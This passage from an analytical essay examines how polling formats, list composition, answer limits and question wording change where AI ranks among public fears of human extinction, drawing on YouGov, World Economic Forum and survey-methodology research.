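about level with an asteroid for fourth of eleven. If it had instead gained the same 10 points, it would be at 26%, level with a pandemic for third. In both cases nuclear war would still lead AI by about 30 points.

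This calculation assumes nothing else on the list had changed. It also starts from the higher of YouGov's two American readings in 2025; the lower, in September, had AI at only 12%. The Observatory's samples of about 300 are too small to establish that the true rise was close to 10 points. Still, even a large gain would probably leave AI well short of first place.

YouGov could check this cheaply by polling another 1,100 or so people. The margin of error on the change since August 2025 would be about 4 points, small enough to detect a rise to 23%.

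### Why concern can grow without a higher place

A threat moves up only when it overtakes another, however much its own figure grows.

In YouGov's April 2023 ratings of nine threats, AI ranked fifth for concern, six points behind climate change and seven behind a pandemic. A ten-point rise in concern about AI alone would have moved it up to third, but it would have stayed fifth if concern about all nine threats had risen by ten points.

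If the other eight causes had stayed at their 2023 levels, AI's 36% in late 2024 would have put it seventh, behind an asteroid and an act of God, and its 45% in April 2026 would have brought it back to fifth. We don't know whether its rank actually changed, because YouGov has not published new ratings of the other causes.

Public worry about the other threats has probably changed too. The war with Iran in 2026 may have increased fear of nuclear war, as the invasion of Ukraine did in Britain, and a serious outbreak of disease would make a pandemic seem more likely. If worry about several threats rises at once, people could become more worried about AI without ranking it higher.

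A change in someone's beliefs may also be too small to alter their answer. Suppose a woman puts the chance of extinction at 10% from nuclear war, 8% from climate change, 6% from a pandemic and 1% from AI. If her estimate for AI rises fivefold to 5%, she still picks the same three causes from YouGov's list. If it rises to 7%, she picks AI instead of a pandemic. If many people are just below that point, a small increase in worry could sharply raise the share who pick AI.

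Jain expects something similar in politics and compares it to the end of Roe v. Wade, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights. Overturning Roe was already unpopular, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Court did it. A disaster involving AI might change the ranking more than years of warnings have.

The growth in concern among liberals may have affected AI's rank less than equal growth among conservatives would have. Among respondents who named any cause in YouGov's August 2025 poll, Democrats used an average of about 2.5 of their three choices and Republicans about 2.2. A Democrat who became more worried about AI was therefore more likely to have to drop another threat to choose it.

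## How the list and the answer format change AI's place

AI's place among threats can change even when nobody's opinion does. As a cause of human extinction, it ranked last of five in one American poll and fifth of eleven in another, with the same four threats above it both times. These are its results under each format:

| Format | Country and date | AI's figure | AI's place | Place among the five shared threats |
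|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | United States, April 2023 | 4% | last of five | last |
| Up to three choices | Britain, mid-2023 | 17% | fifth or sixth of eleven | last |
| Up to three choices | United States, August 2025 | 16% | fifth of eleven | last |
| Rating of likelihood | United States, April 2023 | 44% | seventh of nine | last |
| Rating of concern | United States, April 2023 | 46% | fifth of nine | fourth |
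| Three causes, no list | Britain, summer 2024 | 9% | seventh of 18 at best | last |
| Rating of likelihood, global harm | United States, June 2018 | 45% on average | joint 14th of 15 | – |
| Index of risks to one's country | G7 countries, November 2025 | no single figure | 17th of 32 | – |

The five shared threats are nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic, an asteroid impact and AI. In the British survey without a list, the asteroid category includes other cosmic events. AI came last of these five in every extinction result except the one on concern, where it ranked above an asteroid impact. Its place on a full list therefore depends mostly on how many less feared threats the pollster added. In August 2025, six threats ranked below AI, including a solar flare, a zombie apocalypse and an alien invasion. Without those three, AI would have ranked fifth of eight instead of fifth of eleven,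 with the same 16%.

The answer format has a bigger effect on AI's distance from the top. In April 2023, nuclear war led AI by about ten to one in the single-choice question, but only by 1.6 to one in the likelihood ratings.

### Limits on choice

Suppose ten people rate four threats from 0 to 10 by how likely each is to end humanity. Five of them fear nuclear war most, three climate change and two a pandemic, but all ten put AI second:

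| | Nuclear war | AI | Climate change | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by five people | 9 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Ratings by three people | 6 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Ratings by two people | 6 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Average rating | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| People choosing it if allowed one choice | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| People choosing it if allowed two choices | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

AI ranks last of the four threats when people can choose only one, first when they can choose two, and second when they rate each threat, even though nobody's beliefs differ between the three formats.

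The real public isn't much like these ten people. If AI were most people's second choice, most would pick it when they had three choices, but only 16% of Americans did in YouGov's August 2025 poll. In Britain, 17% did in mid-2023, about six weeks after Rethink Priorities found AI last in the United States. Limiting people to one choice hides some worry about AI, but probably not enough to keep AI out of second place.

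Asking people to pick a single risk can also favour a threat they disagree about. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 1,300 experts, who first picked the one risk most likely to trigger a global crisis in 2026. Adverse outcomes of AI came eighth, chosen by 4%. When the experts rated how severe each risk would be over the next two years, AI came 30th.

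The two questions covered different periods and outcomes, which may explain part of this difference. Disagreement among the experts could explain more of it. Suppose one of ten experts rates AI at 10 and the other nine rate it at 2, while all ten rate inflation at 5 but rate something else higher. AI then gets 10% of the first choices and inflation gets none, although AI's average rating is 2.8 and inflation's is 5.

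Limits on choice can also distort comparisons between groups. Democrats pick climate change far more often than Republicans do, which leaves them fewer choices for AI. Leaving climate change out of the August 2025 answers shows how much this competition could matter. Every 100 Democrats made 164 other choices, of which 12 (7.3%) were for AI. Every 100 Republicans made 185, of which 18 (9.7%) were for AI. If Democrats had made as many other choices as Republicans and divided them in the same way as before, the share choosing AI would have been

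1.85 × 7.3% ≈ 13.5%.

That closes only about a quarter of the six-point gap between the parties, which was small enough to be due to chance. Threats compete much more directly when respondents can choose only one. In August 2025, 56% of Democrats picked climate change. If they had been limited to one answer and had all kept that one, every other threat would have shared the remaining 44%.

### How many answers people give

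When people give more answers, the shares for the threats they name rise, even if they aren't any more worried. In August 2025, Americans made about 208 choices per 100 people surveyed, and 16 of those choices (7.7%) were for AI.

This matters most when comparing the two British surveys, because nine in ten of the people Elsey and Moss surveyed named three causes, while most people picked about two from YouGov's list. Dividing by the number of answers makes the surveys easier to compare. The table assumes 2.1 answers per person for YouGov's list and uses 2.9 for the survey without one:

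| Threat | Chose it from the list, 2023 | Part of all answers | Named it without a list, 2024 | Part of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war (any war, without a list) | 55% | 26% | 75% | 26% |
| Climate change | 38% | 18% | 58% | 20% |
| Pandemic | 29% | 14% | 37% | 13% |
| Asteroid (any cosmic event, without a list) | 20% | 10% | 25% | 9% |
| AI | 17% | 8% | 9% | 3% |

The four familiar threats make up almost the same share of all answers in both surveys, so climate change's 20-point lead in the survey without a list mostly reflects the extra answers people gave there. AI's share, however, is less than half as large without a list. The raw figures of 17% and 9% understate this difference.

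The exact figures depend on how many threats people are assumed to have picked from YouGov's list. If they picked 2.4 each, AI made up 7% of the answers, still more than twice its share without a list. The calculation also counts a third answer the same as a first. If people tend to think of AI last, limiting them to two written answers would have lowered its share below 3%.

### Splitting and merging threats

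When YouGov had Americans rate nuclear weapons and world war separately in April 2023, one broad fear took two of the places above AI.

When people can choose only one threat, splitting a rival threat into two options can raise AI's rank. Suppose 36 people in 100 choose war, 30 climate change, 20 AI and 14 a pandemic, which puts AI third of four. If the pollster splits war into nuclear war, which 19 choose, and other wars, which 17 choose, AI is second of five. Splitting AI, say into terrorists using AI and AI acting on its own, would have the opposite effect because it would divide AI's votes. If people rate each threat instead, both kinds of AI threat could rank high.

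Splitting a danger into parts can also make it seem more likely. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events. Spelling out what an event includes, which they called unpacking, makes people judge it more probable. In one experiment, people put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others, who judged the causes separately, gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for all other natural causes, a total of 73% for the same deaths.

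Doctors make the same error. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave an average of 50% to everything other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy, while those with the long list gave 69%. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

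AI could get a lower percentage in the same way if a pollster asked people to divide 100% between possible causes of extinction and then added more causes to the list. It could get a higher one if it were the only cause named. Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 52 experts in Tel Aviv about a heart attack patient. Each expert judged the chance of just one of four outcomes, such as dying in hospital or living more than ten years. The patient could have only one of the outcomes, but the four average estimates added up to 164%.

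A pollster who asks only for the chance of extinction from AI leaves all the other possibilities unspecified, as Redelmeier and colleagues did. This may account for some of the 15% chance that the median American gave in June 2023. But naming a possibility doesn't always inflate its estimate. One group of medical students put a patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78% on average, and another group put the same patient's chance of dying at 21%, so the two add up to almost 100%. Estimates are inflated when there are more than two possibilities, as there are with causes of extinction.

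Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, described a related bias, which they called partition dependence. They suggested that people start by giving every event on a list the same probability, then don't adjust enough for what they know. In a simple version of this,

stated probability = w × (1 ÷ number of events) + (1 − w) × belief,

where w is the weight a person leaves on the starting point. Take someone who believes AI has a 5% chance of being the cause if humanity goes extinct, and let w be one third. With five causes listed, the stated probability is

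⅓ × 20% + ⅔ × 5% = 10%.

With eleven causes, AI's probability is about 6%. If the pollster goes back to five causes but splits AI into two items, AI's starting point rises from one fifth to two sixths, and the combined probability of its two items rises to about 14%.

In this model, the bias narrows the gaps between threats without changing their order, because every threat on a given list gets the same starting point. AI would look closer to nuclear war than people believe it is, but would not rank higher. The order can change only when the list groups threats differently.

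Later research supports the general idea but suggests that the effect is smaller than it first seemed. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) found that people's estimates of the chance that Sunday will be the hottest day of the week depend on whether the wording brings to mind two possibilities (Sunday is hottest or it isn't) or seven, an effect called partition dependence. According to Peer Community In, a peer-review organisation run by researchers, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated several of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans and found the effect in most of the scenarios, but it was weaker.

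When people's probability estimates add up to more than 100%, asking for frequencies instead of percentages may reduce the excess. Tversky and Koehler found that it was smaller when people judged how often something happens than when they judged its probability. Extinction happens at most once, so a pollster would have to ask something like "in how many of 1,000 possible futures does it happen?", which people may find just as hard to answer.

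### Choosing from a list or writing an answer

Pollsters compared answer lists with open-ended questions long before they asked about AI. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes experiments in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans what they most preferred in a job. Some respondents chose from a card with five options, and others answered in their own words.

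| What people most preferred | From the card | In their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Important work and a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |

The shares for high income and job security were almost the same in both versions. Almost 60% of the answers people gave in their own words fitted none of the five options, but only 1% of those who saw the card gave an answer that wasn't on it. A list therefore makes some answers more popular and nearly eliminates others. In August 2025, only 5% of Americans chose "other" instead of a threat on YouGov's list. AI's fall from 17% to 9% in Britain is small compared with the fall for advancement.

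To check whether they had simply chosen poor options, Schuman and Presser wrote a new list from people's unprompted answers and repeated the experiment twice. The new options still covered only 58% of the answers people gave in their own words, and the differences between the formats remained. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most, and it also got very different results with a list than without one.

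Answers in people's own words aren't necessarily closer to what they believe. Schuman and Presser presented indirect evidence that a well-made list sometimes gives more valid answers, while Geer concluded from an experiment that written open-ended answers reflect what matters to people. The format can also create or remove differences between groups. Men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement when they chose from the card, but not when they answered freely. A gap over AI between men and women, or between parties, might likewise appear in only one format.

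The order of the options matters less. Kalton and Schuman report that people choosing from a written list slightly favour the first option. In experiments where interviewers read the options aloud, the first option gained about two percentage points, close to what chance could produce. An effect that size could have swapped AI with the extreme seismic event, which was one point behind AI in August 2025, but not with the asteroid, which was six points ahead.

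Order could matter more in opt-in panels if some members answer without reading. Pew Research Center (2026) used the size of order effects as one of three measures of data quality when it tested ways to remove bogus respondents from an online sample of 11,114 Americans. Careless answers would also inflate the bottom of a ranking. If 5% of a sample ticked two of eleven threats at random, each threat would gain

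0.05 × 2 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.009,

or almost one point. That would be a large part of the 2% who chose an alien invasion in August 2025, but only a small part of AI's 16%.

Ratings depend on how easily people can say they have no opinion. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, first asking whether people had an opinion typically raised the share who said they didn't know by 20 to 25 percentage points. George Bishop and colleagues found that the increase was far larger for unfamiliar topics than for familiar ones. AI is probably less familiar than nuclear war, and in 2018 more Americans answered "don't know" about AI than about natural disasters.

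Such a filter could widen the gap between AI and nuclear weapons. Suppose it removed 30% of the people who called extinction from AI likely in April 2023, but only 5% of those who said the same of nuclear weapons. AI would fall from 44% to 31% and nuclear weapons from 70% to about 67%, widening the gap from 26 points to about 36. Pollsters can mostly avoid this by also reporting results among people with an opinion. Schuman and Presser found that the two versions of a question usually gave similar results once they left out the "don't knows".

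The CAIS question instead asked people whether they agreed that AI belongs alongside nuclear war, and people may agree with such statements too readily. Schuman and Presser asked some people whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, and gave others the reverse statement. In the first group, 59.6% put more blame on individuals by agreeing, but only 43.2% of the second group did so by disagreeing. The average of the two is 51.4%, about eight points below the result from the first wording. If the CAIS question worked the same way, the 59% of Americans who agreed with it would shrink to about 51%.

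### Outcome, time horizon and label

A change from national to global problems, or from the present to the future, can turn a ranking upside down. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, randomly gave 906 Americans one of four versions of the question about the most important problem. These are the shares whose first answer was the economy, the environment or nuclear weapons:

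| Wording in 2009 | Economy and unemployment | Global warming and the environment | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% | 3% |
| Most serious future problem for the world "if nothing is done to stop it" | 10% | 25% | 2% |

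The environment rose from near the bottom to first place. Yeager and colleagues found almost the same contrast between the first and last wordings by telephone (2% and 21%) and in an online opt-in panel (1% and 21%). Each respondent got a randomly chosen wording, so differences between respondents can't explain the result.

The question includes the phrase "if nothing is done to stop it" because some people might think a problem is very serious but expect society to solve it. Similarly, some of the Americans who rejected the CAIS statement said humans would keep AI under control, and they might have ranked AI higher if they had been asked to imagine that nobody tried to control it.

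Nuclear weapons hardly gained from any of the changes, though they too threaten the whole world. Asking about global, long-term threats doesn't move every global danger up, so the experiment can't show how far AI would rise.

The World Economic Forum's survey gives more direct evidence that AI ranks higher over a longer period. Experts put AI 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest climb of any risk. The same experts rated the same risks for both periods, so neither the sample nor the list can explain the change. However, they were not randomly assigned to one period, and experts who rate a risk twice may feel that they ought to give different answers. The survey also measured how severe experts thought each risk was, not what the public thought would cause extinction.

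A person can give AI different places over different periods without being inconsistent. Suppose a man thinks that nuclear war has a 1% chance of ending humanity every year, while AI has no chance for five years and a 2% chance in each year after that. For simplicity, the chances below treat each threat as if it were the only one:

| Period | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.9% | 0% |
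| 10 years | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 18.2% | 26.1% |

He would rank nuclear war first over five years and AI first over twenty. YouGov's three-choice question doesn't specify a time period, so two people who share these beliefs could give different answers.

The outcome can reverse the order as well. Suppose someone thinks a pandemic has a 20% chance of killing a tenth of humanity this century, with one such pandemic in a thousand going on to kill everyone. The same person gives AI a 5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, with one such disaster in ten leading to extinction. The pandemic is four times as likely to cause a catastrophe, but the chances of extinction are

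0.20 × 0.001 = 0.02% for the pandemic and 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% for AI.

No pollster appears to have randomly assigned some people to rank threats by their risk of causing catastrophe and others to rank the same threats by their risk of causing extinction. The Munich index and YouGov's list rank AI and the nuclear danger in opposite orders, but they differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the outcome people were asked about.

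Even less is known about the effect of the label given to AI. YouGov and the Munich survey both mention robots beside AI, while the World Economic Forum asks about "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". Mentioning robots might attract people who don't think of robots as AI, or put off people who associate robots with films. YouGov's list also includes a zombie apocalypse and an alien invasion, which could equally make AI look like another fantasy or make it look sensible by comparison.

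### Dangers that overlap

Most lists treat AI as separate from the other dangers, though a pandemic caused by a virus designed with AI could also count as an AI catastrophe. The World Economic Forum suggests this kind of overlap as one reason AI ranked 30th in its two-year outlook, since experts may regard AI as part of more immediate risks, such as armed conflict or disinformation.

In the August 2025 American results, AI's rank could depend on whether a pandemic made with AI's help is counted under AI or under pandemics. If a quarter of the 26% who chose a pandemic were thinking of one made this way, counting them under AI would raise AI to 22.5% and lower pandemics to 19.5%. AI would then be third of eleven, just ahead of an asteroid.

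The correction could also lower AI's rank. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 52% of Americans were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI acting on its own. If the people who chose AI from YouGov's list split the same way, about ten of AI's 16 points came from worry about misuse. Counting those ten points under the weapons or diseases that people might create with AI would leave AI with about 6%, ninth of eleven.

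Both calculations rely on guesses about what people had in mind, and they assume that nobody ticked both headings. They show that AI could rank third or ninth without any change in people's fears.

A pollster could avoid the problem by defining the AI threat as a system acting against human wishes and listing misuse separately. The pollster could also leave AI off the list, then ask how much it would add to each of the other dangers. This would give AI no place in the ranking, but it may be closer to how people who worry about misuse see the danger.

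### A survey that could separate the effects

The experiments show that listing an option, unpacking a description or changing the scope and period of a question can change people's answers. None of them involved ranking AI against other causes of extinction, so the size of each effect for AI has to be inferred from surveys that differ in several ways. For example, the British fall from 17% to 9% could be due to the absence of a list, the 14 months between the surveys, the different panels or the 100-year limit that only Elsey and Moss set.

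A split-sample survey would separate these effects by drawing one sample in one week and randomly giving each person one version of the question. Four groups would all consider human extinction over the same period:

1. The first picks one cause from a list of eight.
2. The second picks up to three from the same list.
3. The third rates the likelihood of all eight.
4. The fourth writes down three causes without seeing a list.

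The pollster would show the options in random order and sort the written answers into the same eight threats plus an "other" category. If AI ranked last in the first group but in the middle in the third, a limit on choices would be lowering its rank. If AI made up a much larger share of answers in the second group than in the fourth, the list would be raising its share.

Researchers could also vary other features at random within these groups, as Yeager and colleagues did when they tested twelve wordings in one survey. Half of each group could answer about the next ten years and half about the next hundred. In the three groups with a list, half could see "artificial intelligence" and half "robots / artificial intelligence". A separate random half of those three groups could see nuclear war and other wars as two items.

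Detecting a difference as large as the one between 17% and 9% would take only about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.17 × 0.83 + 0.09 × 0.91) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 270

people in each group, or around 470 after allowing for weighting. To detect a rise from 16% to 21%, each group would need about 1,600, or roughly 6,500 people in all. This is feasible, since YouGov put its first question about AI and extinction to more than 20,000 Americans. Even so, a change of label would have to move AI's share by about seven points to show up reliably within the three-choice group.

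Everyone could then answer a second version of the question, which would show whether people who pick nuclear war as the most likely cause tend to rate AI second. Yeager and colleagues asked for two answers in their telephone survey but compared only the first answers, because answering one version can influence the answer to the next.

Such a survey could measure how much each format changes AI's place, but it couldn't show which format is right. Kalton and Schuman point out that opinions can't be checked against an outside record, so these experiments test whether answers are consistent, not whether they are valid. The pollster has to choose a format based on what they want to know. Ratings are better for finding out how worried people are about each threat, while asking people to pick one threat is better for finding out which they consider most likely.
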